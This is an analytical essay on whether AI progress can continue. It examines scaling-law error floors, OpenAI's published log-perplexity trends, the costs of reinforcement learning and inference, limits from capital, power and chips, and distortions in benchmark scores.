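The million-fold figure assumes that the error could fall all the way to zero. It can't, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. Later formulas therefore add a floor:

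$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the floor $L_\infty$ at 1.69 for their training text. Their fit implies that the part of the error above the floor shrinks as compute grows, with an exponent of about 0.15, so halving that part takes roughly 90 times the compute. That is still a large increase, but anyone who quotes the million-fold figure should say which error is being halved.

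The usual reply is that error is not the same as capability. The error in these formulas is log-perplexity, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute it. For every token in a text, you take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, then average the results. A log-perplexity of 0.91 means that the model assigned the right token a probability of about 40% on (geometric) average, and 0.76 means about 47%. This small difference per token multiplies over a passage, so over 100 tokens the second model assigns the real text a probability about 3.3 million ($e^{15}$) times as high as the first model does.

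If an agent has a 1% chance of ruining a long task at each step, it has even odds of getting through 69 steps. Halving that chance to 0.5% doubles the number of steps to 138. But nobody has a formula that turns log-perplexity into a failure rate per step, so we can't use the scaling law to predict what a model with a given log-perplexity will be able to do.

### OpenAI's record of its own pretraining

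Until late 2026, outsiders had to guess where the leading developers stood on this curve. In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the log-perplexity of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onward. A base model has had only pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. OpenAI tested the models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the most recent models score below 0.8.

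Most of the improvement since GPT-4 is recent. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

OpenAI's chart has the date on its horizontal axis. Raschka takes the chart as confirmation that pretraining never hit a plateau, but he would like to see it with training FLOP on that axis instead. That version would help readers choose between the two readings, because a chart by date can't show whether a gain came from a better method or from more training compute.

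Kaplan's exponent gives a rough idea of how much growth in effective compute the two slopes would require. Starting from a log-perplexity of 0.9, a fall of 0.022 in a year would take about 1.6x growth, and a fall of 0.156 would take about 45x. The exponent comes from different text and doesn't account for the floor, so neither number is an estimate for OpenAI. Still, 1.6x is well below the fivefold yearly growth in the world's AI computing and 45x is far above it, as you would expect if a company postponed its larger pretraining runs for a few years and then caught up.

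There is independent evidence that this happened. In late 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this partly to a chip shortage. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would have needed about 800,000 H100s for months, and even a less demanding version would have occupied around half of the company's GPUs. OpenAI also needed its GPUs to serve users and run experiments.

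In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that catching up should be the default explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and Greg Brockman described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's trend line bends at that same point. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but OpenAI's own explanation is similar. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation, though he adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

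If the company was catching up, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide than either the old rate or the recent one. Log-perplexity fell by 0.15 in roughly three and a half years, from GPT-4's level in March 2023 to about 0.76 in 2026. That is 0.043 a year, about twice the old rate, whereas the recent rate is about seven times the old one. The next few models should show which rate to use. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the recent rate, 17 months at the average rate and almost three years at the old one.

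Some of the bend may also come from how OpenAI measured it. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects such an artefact. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which OpenAI replaced when it released GPT-4o in 2024. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary makes fewer, longer tokens, and each is harder to predict. Suppose a text has 100 tokens under the old tokenizer and 95 under the new one. A model that predicts the whole text as well as before would go from 0.91 to about 0.96. If OpenAI did not correct for this, progress between GPT-4 and the models of 2025 looks smaller than it was, which exaggerates the bend. This would not explain the fall during 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

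Ord has also objected that OpenAI measured perplexity on code, and recent models train on more code. Ivanov analyzed 19 open models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* and found that the choice between code, web text and other material made little difference, which suggests that the objection matters less than it sounds. Microsoft has since run its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test text, with the same tokenizer, and reported 0.819, about level with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

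### Better models with the same error

OpenAI's models show how loosely error and usefulness are connected. On thezvi's reading of the chart, GPT-4 differed little from GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, yet no programmer would go back to GPT-4. Users were lukewarm about GPT-4.5, though it scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. A log-perplexity chart would not have shown most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025.

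Ivanov estimated how much progress such a chart misses. He measured the log-perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight (downloadable) reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He then fitted a formula predicting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its log-perplexity and release date. With log-perplexity held fixed, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of their pace (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) came without any improvement in the base models' predictions.

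Nineteen models is a small sample, and the result may not carry over to models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It also doesn't show where the other half of the pace came from, because the release date stands in for everything that changed after pretraining. Later models had more reinforcement learning, but they also wrote longer answers, which cost more to produce.

### What reinforcement learning buys

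Ord thinks these later stages are a poor substitute for pretraining. In pretraining, the model gets a correction on every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. It therefore learns much less from the same amount of computing.

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots the model's score on a mathematics competition against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the compute used for answering. The score rises in roughly a straight line in both charts when compute is on a logarithmic scale, but the line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep. An equal gain therefore takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. For example, a gain that takes 100 times as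 much compute for answering would take about 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning.

It nevertheless produced large gains in 2025, which Ord attributes to developers starting from almost nothing. Suppose a developer spends 1 unit of compute on pretraining and 0.1 on reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold takes the total from 1.1 to 2, less than double. The next tenfold increase takes it from 2 to 11. Ord estimated in 2026 that developers had about one tenfold increase left before reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining, and could manage perhaps one more after that. He expected a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027.

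He also argues that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from making models good at using long answers, so the customer pays for it again with every question. A METR chart of performance against the number of tokens a model uses offers some support. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that, on this chart, OpenAI's o1 does better at small token budgets than the later o3 and GPT-5, which are ahead only when they can write more.

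However, the slopes from o1 are weak evidence for a forecast. They come from one company, one early model and one kind of test, and researchers have had two years to improve the method. Developers can also turn answers that took a lot of computation into training data. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that Anthropic had trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and instead of releasing it, used it to generate data and judge outputs for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A company can likewise train its next model on long chains of reasoning so that it reaches the answer in fewer steps.

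The record since o1 doesn't show the gains running out either. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions) reports that the frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and has risen at a roughly constant rate since. Almost all of that speedup came from OpenAI. The scores of Anthropic's models didn't accelerate in 2024, but began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, which nostalgebraist suspects is the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

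If the windfall were nearly used up, OpenAI's line should have bent back down. But the index doesn't account for how many tokens models use, so growing inference budgets could be holding the line up. Ord himself noted that a test that ignores cost might barely show the problem he describes. Checking this requires looking at what the models cost to run.

### Ord's hourly cost

METR's time horizons reflect the best performance it can get from each model, whatever the cost. In December 2025, Ord asked what that performance costs per hour of human work:

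$$\text{hourly cost} = \frac{\text{cost of attempting a task at the model's 50\% time horizon}}{\text{time the task takes a human}}$$

If a model with a two-hour horizon costs $20 to attempt a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $10, even if it finishes in five minutes. People are the natural comparison because their hourly cost barely changes with task length, so an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job.

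Ord used a METR chart, published with GPT-5, that shows how the time horizon $T$ of several models grows with the money $c$ spent on each task. He didn't use METR's total spending on each model, because METR often keeps a model running long after it has stopped improving. He marked two points on each curve. The *sweet spot* is where the model's hourly cost, $c/T$, is lowest. Beyond it, each extra dollar adds less to the horizon. The *saturation point* is where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. If that rate held, doubling the horizon would take $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times the money.

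The table gives his readings, with the cost of a whole attempt worked out where he states the length of the task.

| Model and point on its curve | Cost per hour of human work | Cost of one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, sweet spot | $0.40 | – |
| Grok 4, start of its final plateau | $13 | – |
| o3, sweet spot | $40 | – |
| o3, at its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | about $10 |
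| GPT-5, 2-hour tasks | $120 | $240 |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $180 for 1.5 hours |

Between the two rows, GPT-5's tasks get 2.7 times as long and cost about 25 times as much. At this end of the curve, users get a longer time horizon mostly by paying more. These prices are also per attempt, and at a 50% horizon half of the attempts fail. If a program can check the result and each attempt is independent of the last, a success takes two attempts on average, which raises the price to about $700 an hour for o3 and $240 for GPT-5.

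Across the models on the chart, longer time horizons went with higher hourly costs at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. Ord concludes that part of the growth in time horizons comes from unsustainable increases in inference spending, and that practical use will fall further behind the headline figures. He calls the evidence moderate. The OpenAI models looked oddly expensive next to those from Anthropic and xAI, but METR seems to have estimated their prices from o1's, so their true costs may be several times lower. Ord also had data on only a handful of models, and some curves turn up at the end because a model didn't submit its answer until its budget had nearly run out.

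He also acknowledges that he never plotted hourly cost against release date. His conclusion about time therefore rests on a correlation between models. Some release dates don't fit that conclusion. Grok 4, from July 2025, has the same $0.40 sweet spot as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. GPT-5 came out about four months after o3 and could do two-hour tasks at about a third of the hourly rate o3 needed for 1.5-hour tasks. Both prices may contain the same error, but it would largely cancel out in the comparison.

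### The falling price of the same result

The price of a given level of capability, meanwhile, has fallen very quickly. In the spring of 2024, Anthropic's best model was Claude 3 Opus, which cost $75 per million output tokens. That June, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $15, a fifth of the price, and reported that it beat Opus on a number of benchmarks.

In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI found that the price per token of reaching a fixed score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold. Because the range is so wide, the rate for one benchmark may not apply to another.

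Token prices also leave out how many tokens a model needs. If the price per token falls fivefold but a reasoning model writes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much as before. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) instead measures the cost of running whole benchmarks, and finds that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. That is much slower than Epoch AI's median, and it is easier to compare with Ord's figure because he also counts the cost of whole tasks.

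Lower prices have several causes, including cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of better methods by looking only at open models, which many competing companies can offer, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. After these adjustments, prices still fell about 3x a year.

That is close to an earlier estimate for training, although the two measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months, a 2.8x reduction each year. The 95% interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or 5.3x to 1.8x a year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow between 9x and 26x a year. A capability score that follows the logarithm of effective compute would rise about 50% faster at the high end of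 that range than at the low end, and much of the disagreement about future progress falls between the two.

### How long a new capability stays too expensive

Ord's finding is about cost at the frontier, so these price declines don't contradict it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to him that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast, so the burden on any particular capability is temporary.

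You can work out how long it lasts. If a capability costs $H$ an hour when it first appears, a human costs $W$, and the price falls by a factor $f$ each year, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\ln(H/W)}{\ln f}$$

For o3 at its full horizon, $H$ is $350 and $W$ is $120. If $H$ falls fivefold a year, the wait is about eight months, and if it falls tenfold, the wait is just under six. Counting two attempts for every success raises $H$ to $700 and the wait to between nine and thirteen months. This delay matters to anyone planning to use the model, but it is short compared with the several years over which people extrapolate time horizons.

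Ord's stronger claim is that the delay keeps growing. Under the same formula, that depends on whether the hourly cost at the frontier rises. If it stayed at $350, every new capability would become affordable six to eight months after it first appeared, and the affordable horizon would grow as fast as the headline one. If instead the hourly cost at the frontier tripled every year while the price of any fixed capability fell fivefold, each year would add $\ln 3 / \ln 5$, or about 0.68 years, to the wait. A horizon that doubled every six months in METR's tests would then double about every ten months at a price people would pay. Progress in practical use would still be exponential, but about 40% slower than if the hourly cost stayed constant. Nobody has published a reliable series for how fast frontier hourly costs are growing, so the size of this effect is unknown.

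### Telling capability gained from capability bought

The clearest way to compare two models is to test them at the same budgets and plot each one's performance against cost per task. A better model shifts the whole curve, while a bigger budget only moves you along it. A single score for each model doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the budget.

The split is not always clean. Take two invented models:

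| | $1 per task | $10 per task |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 50% |
| New model | 45% | 70% |

A headline comparing the old model at $1 with the new one at $10 would report a gain of 30 points. The new model accounts for 5 of these on its own, because it scores that much higher at $1. The larger budget accounts for another 10, because the old model would have gained them too. The other 15 appear only when the new model gets the larger budget. Ord could attribute them to spending, because they disappear at the smaller budget, while his critics could attribute them to the new model, because the old one doesn't gain them at any budget in the table. A large share of reasoning models' gains seems to be of this third kind, judging by how o1 beats its successors on small budgets.

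If a later model delivers 70% for $1, those 15 points have become an ordinary improvement, and the early users only paid to have them sooner. If 70% still costs $10 two years later, the gain came from spending more on each task. When a developer announces a record, the figures to look for are therefore the cost per successful task, the number of attempts behind the score, and the previous model's result on the same budget. For pretraining, the equivalent is the chart Raschka asked for, which plots log-perplexity against training compute.

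## Checking whether money, power and chip supply can keep growing

Developers can get better results by using more compute only while someone can supply it. Supplying it takes money, electricity and chips, and AI's use of each can outgrow the amount available. When use grows much faster than supply, a larger supply delays the shortage only briefly. If AI's use of an input grows fivefold a year and the supply grows 5% a year, starting with ten times the supply delays the shortage by only about 18 months.

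To find which input runs short first, compare its growth with the size of the pool. If AI uses a share $x$ of the pool today and could take at most a share $s$, the time left in years is

$$t = \frac{\ln(s/x)}{\ln(g/p)}$$

where $g$ is the yearly growth factor of AI's use and $p$ that of the pool. The input with the smallest $t$ sets the limit. The hard part is choosing $s$, because nobody knows in advance how much of an economy's money or electricity people will let one industry take. Prices and delivery times give a second clue, since an input in short supply gets dearer or arrives late while the others wait for it.

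### Spending against cash flow and GDP

Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at about $437 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) adds up 2026 guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to $720–740 billion, roughly two-thirds more. For 2027 he quotes company statements without figures, such as Amazon's "meaningfully more", but he thinks a trillion dollars is likely. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate as high as $1,163 billion.

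Together, the four companies' capital spending already exceeds the cash their operations bring in. Free cash flow is the cash left from operations after capital spending. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, puts the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google and Meta at minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier. Microsoft still had plus $18.6 billion. Since the four spent $207 billion, their operations must have brought in about $180 billion. The companies have to cover the gap by borrowing, selling shares or drawing on savings.

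Outside investors can draw on a larger pool of money. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives last year's world GDP as $118 trillion. The table below starts from spending of $730 billion in 2026 and assumes that world GDP grows 5% a year in dollars. Its thresholds of 2% and 5% of GDP are arbitrary. The world's total investment, from houses to power stations, is roughly a quarter of GDP, so 5% of GDP would be about a fifth of all investment.

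| Growth in spending per year | Where the rate comes from | Years from 2026 to 2% of world GDP | Years to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.37x | $1 trillion in 2027 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| 1.67x | The rise from 2025 to 2026 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 3.4x | Fivefold growth in compute, if performance per dollar rises 49% a year | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Dettmers gave no calculation for his "one, maybe two" years, but the 3.4x row is close to one. Spending would pass 5% of world GDP in under two years if it had to keep compute growing fivefold a year.

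The companies are not on that path, though. With performance per dollar rising 49% a year, they can buy about 2.5 times as much new compute each year if spending grows 1.67x annually, and about twice as much if it grows 1.37x. The invented example of a compute slowdown assumed this doubling, and the capability score in it rose a third more slowly. Financial limits are therefore more likely to slow compute growth gradually than to end it on a particular date, and by this measure the slowdown may have begun.

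Three things weaken that conclusion. Creative Strategies finds that chips and other equipment now take about 66% of spending, up from a historical half, so spending on them has grown faster than the total. There are also new buyers, such as SpaceX, which plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88.1 billion this year, according to Finance.ua. Adding it to the four raises growth from 1.37x to about 1.56x. A developer can also put a larger share of its chips into one training run, but that gain, like the gain from better utilisation, ends once the share reaches its maximum.

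### Revenue as funding and as a sign of demand

Investors will cover the gap for as long as they expect revenue to close it. The most reliable figures come from Anthropic, which published a prospectus for its share listing on 26 October and has amended it since. Interim figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited, but the company is legally responsible for them. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and about $11.6 billion in the second. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) reports about $17.0 billion for the third quarter, from the amended filing.

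Anthropic's revenue would grow about 36-fold in a year at its second-quarter growth rate, but 4.7-fold at its third-quarter rate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the third quarter a rough patch in which Anthropic's models lost ground to rivals, and expects growth to pick up again.

Anthropic's revenue growth may be slowing. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and asked whether Anthropic would keep its pace once it could no longer take customers from OpenAI. Third-quarter growth looks more like OpenAI's rate, but that is only one quarter, and even 4.7-fold growth is much faster than the growth in capital spending.

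Most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half reflects a rise in the value of bonds that convert into its shares. Its operating loss was $693 million. Its purchase commitments are the larger financial risk. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* puts them at $895.4 billion, plus an estimated $150–175 billion under contracts without fixed amounts. Mint reports that about half of the fixed obligations fall due by the end of 2030, which comes to a little over $100 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year. Anthropic therefore needs revenue to keep growing, though not nearly as fast as it has so far.

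Anthropic also has cash reserves, which Mowshowitz puts at $131 billion. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company planned on 17 November to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would bring in about $59 billion before fees.

Revenue also shows how much customers want the product. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He adds that the price of renting compute, which used to fall about 30% a year, had just risen 30% in four months. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply. Both facts suggest that customers have not lost interest.

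But some of the demand is circular. Several companies that sell computing to Anthropic have also invested in it. Google and Amazon count its payments as cloud revenue, so adding cloud revenue to Anthropic's revenue counts some dollars twice. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint thinks these customers probably include other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers.

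### Power and permits

SpaceX's Colossus 2 shows how quickly one site can grow. Its generating capacity is projected to rise from 0.4 gigawatts (GW) in January to 2.4 GW by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW. But emissions rules will eventually limit the site to about 1.24 GW from its own turbines, and SpaceX has promised to phase out the temporary turbines by July 2027.

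Developers build their own power stations because connecting to the grid is slow. The data vendor SynMax puts the wait for a grid connection and transformers at three to seven years. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect more than half of each year's new data centres to generate power on site by 2028. On-site generation can also be delayed. SemiAnalysis reports that permit delays forced an Oracle project and a Nebius project to switch to fuel cells, which pollute less.

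Announced data-centre capacity is a poor guide to how much can be built, because developers announce far more than they build. According to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), companies have announced 300 GW of US data centres for 2027 to 2030, but Rystad expects 121 GW to be built. It forecasts about 177 GW of installed capacity at the end of 2029. At full load, that capacity would use about a third as much electricity as the whole United States uses today, which averages roughly 500 GW. Supplying that much power would be hard without many new power stations, and voters would probably notice the increase.

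Texas has the largest planned share of any state. In August its governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data centres, and the grid operator stopped approving large new connections. The state's environmental regulator stopped issuing permits in September and resumed on 17 November. In late November the grid operator's pause was still in force, and the audit was due by 10 December. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has pledged a new moratorium from 19 January until the legislature passes protections.

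Estimates of the damage differ mostly because some count all the capacity a pause could affect, while others count only the capacity that would open late. Doan, Ford and Eckhouse report in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval* that Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research said Hinojosa's win exposed 13 GW in Texas. He expected projects that have power but no environmental permit to slip by 12 to 18 months. Rystad Energy estimates that a new pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW, or 2.5% of its forecast to 2030. Slow construction matters far more than the pauses. Rystad finds that it already pushes nearly a third of the capacity the firm expects for 2027–28 past its planned year.

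The rules for reserving grid capacity may outlast any pause. From January, Virginia will require 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a 1 GW site. These requirements will deter speculative projects more than others.

### Memory and advanced chips

Nearly all advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that NVIDIA earned about $100 billion using only 20% of TSMC's capacity, while TSMC had invested $150 billion over five years. Money for new factories is available, but supply is limited by how long they take to build and how much demand TSMC is willing to bet on.

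AI can still take capacity from phones and other products for a while. If NVIDIA's demand for TSMC's output doubles each year and TSMC expands by 20% a year, NVIDIA would use all of TSMC's capacity in about three years. After that, chip output could grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, plus any gains from better designs.

Analysts disagree about whether chips or power will run short first. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel wrote in *Datacenters 2027* (19 October 2026) that memory and logic chips might become the tightest constraint in 2027–28, once many new data centres open. SynMax expects power to run short first. Chipmakers release a new generation every 12 to 18 months, so chips could lose their value while they wait for a grid connection. The answer depends on how many data centres open on time. Finished halls without servers would mean a chip shortage, while chips in warehouses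 would mean a power shortage.

Late deliveries are already holding back some spending. Microsoft had the money, but in October it cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

### Is the build-out stalling or speeding up?

The case for a stall grew in late October and early November. The four big spenders lost $900 billion in market value on 29 October, after their quarterly results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). On 3 November, US voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures and elected governors who had promised tighter rules. The next morning, OpenAI's leaders discussed whether to lower their expectations for data-centre capacity in 2027, according to a person familiar with the conversation cited in Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*. By midday on 5 November,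 the Nasdaq was down more than 5%, according to Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums* (2026), a partisan article that attributes the fall to the election.

Share prices that month are hard to interpret because NVIDIA was also in a leadership crisis. Mowshowitz reports that the market later fell so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Credit markets give clearer evidence. Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* describes smaller cloud companies losing access to funding. Bonds from September at one of them, CoreWeave, are trading at 67 cents on the dollar, and the head of another, Nebius, called some sources of capital "temporarily closed". Microsoft could still sell $25 billion of debt, so capital has become scarce for weak borrowers first.

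Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its third five-yearly report on 10 November. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel of 12 experts found that new high-quality data for scaling is running short and that compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel also found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or company returns, and concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way".

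That last finding is about businesses that use AI, and revenue can still grow fast for those that sell it. If customers never see a return, that revenue will eventually fall, but the finding doesn't show when. The panel thinks AI will keep improving through better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning, so it doesn't predict a plateau. In the effective-compute formula, growth would then come largely from algorithmic efficiency instead of spending.

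The evidence for a speed-up comes mostly from data centre construction. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel forecast that the world will add more than 50 GW of data centres in 2027, about as much as it had built in total by the end of 2024. They count over 24 GW at 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction. Those campuses alone would nearly supply the roughly 25 GW that the investor Brad Gerstner had guessed would get built. They also report slightly under $1 trillion of binding leases signed so far in 2026.

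All three work for SemiAnalysis, which sells this data to the industry, but the firm's later work is more cautious about 2028. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and colleagues, 1 November 2026) reported that builders had started on roughly three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in the top 20 US states in 2027. It forecast another 62.2 GW nationally for 2028, most of which had not been started. Together that makes 96 GW in two years, while Rystad Energy, writing after the election, expects about 72 GW. The gap is eight times the delay that Rystad expects from a new Texas pause, so ordinary uncertainty about construction matters more than the political news.

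The two cases mostly concern different years. Builders have largely settled the supply for 2027, and it points to faster growth. Supply for 2028 and after depends on permits and funding that developers have yet to secure.

### How long a shock takes to reach the models

A refused permit affects models only after a long delay. Suppose a moratorium pushes a campus's opening back 15 months, from mid-2028 to the autumn of 2029. If installing the chips, training a model and testing it take most of a year, the first model affected would be released in 2030.

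A funding shock can reduce the supply of compute faster. Equipment takes about two-thirds of the money, and companies can still cancel chip orders when it is too late to abandon a half-finished building, so a credit squeeze might have this effect within a year or so. Binding leases slow the effect, and a developer short of chips can protect its next training run for a while by serving fewer users.

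Microsoft may be an example of the lag. SemiAnalysis noticed in December 2024 that the company had sharply cut its leasing of data centres. Microsoft later reversed course and signed contracts for 10 GW in 2026, but in October of that year it still could not meet demand. Late suppliers were part of the reason, and the earlier pause may have been too.

The quality of models released in 2027 will therefore be little evidence of whether the build-out survived the November 2026 election. Strong releases would not prove that it did, and weak ones would need some other explanation.

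### Pauses chosen for safety

In 2026, leading developers also paused some training and held back some releases because they judged the risks too high. On a chart of released models, such a pause looks like a shortage. If a capability score normally rises 12 points a year and a developer stops for three months, the score would rise only 9 points that year. Someone fitting a line to that year would report a 25% slowdown, even though the supply of money, power and chips was unaffected.

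A compute shortage raises rental prices and leaves developers training on whatever they can get, whereas during a voluntary pause construction continues and the developer's chips are free for other work. If research also continues, the next release may return to the old trend line. When a developer delays a release rather than halting a training run, the finished model already exists inside the company. The date a model finished training, where developers disclose it, is therefore a better basis for a trend than its release date.

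The moratoriums in Texas and elsewhere are political choices, so they aren't evidence of what engineers could build. But they reduce supply, so their effect belongs with the limits on inputs.

Voluntary restraint could also start to affect inputs. Fitzgerald names serious "pacing" of the industry as what might keep capital spending below a trillion dollars in 2027. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down alone and wants any pacing to cover the whole industry. If the companies agreed to slow down, investors might finance fewer data centres, and a decision made for safety would then look like a shortage of capital in the spending figures.

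## Reading benchmark scores and combined capability indices

A slowdown or speed-up in AI progress has to appear in what models can do, whatever happens to money, power and chips. Most claims about what models can do are based on benchmark scores, usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. A chart of these percentages curves even when models improve at a constant rate.

### How percentages distort a trend

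The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Suppose a developer releases a model every half-year, and each time the natural logarithm of the odds rises by one, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Starting from 5%, the scores would look like this:

| Months | Log-odds | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.9 | 5% | – |
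| 6 | −1.9 | 13% | 8 |
| 12 | −0.9 | 28% | 15 |
| 18 | 0.1 | 51% | 23 |
| 24 | 1.1 | 74% | 23 |
| 30 | 2.1 | 89% | 15 |
| 36 | 3.1 | 96% | 7 |

An observer would report accelerating progress after 18 months and a plateau after three years, although the pace never changed. Near the top of the scale, the failure rate is a better measure of progress, because the last step adds only 7 points to the score but cuts failures from 11% to 4.5%.

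Plotting the log-odds straightens the curve but can't recover information that the test no longer provides. For a score $p$ on $n$ independent questions, the standard error of the log-odds is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}$. With 100 questions, that is 0.2 at a score of 50% and 0.5 at 96%, so half a year of progress is five standard errors in the middle of the scale but only two near the top. Saturation therefore makes progress harder to detect, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The bottom of the scale has the same problem, because two very different models can both score zero.

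### What has to stay the same between two scores

A difference between two scores is evidence about the models only if the rest of the test stayed the same. Changing the harness alone can change a score substantially. Dettmers's harness repairs, for example, raised a small model's score on SWE-bench from 0% to 24%.

A recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on a harness with OpenAI-designed features for managing the model's context, the text it can see at one time. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the 99.9% score.

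Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness is a gain of about 33 points over that score. Its 99.9% is a gain of about 70 points, but more than half of that comes from the change of harness. The standard harness is better for comparing models, while the 99.9% shows what Astra can do with its maker's own software.

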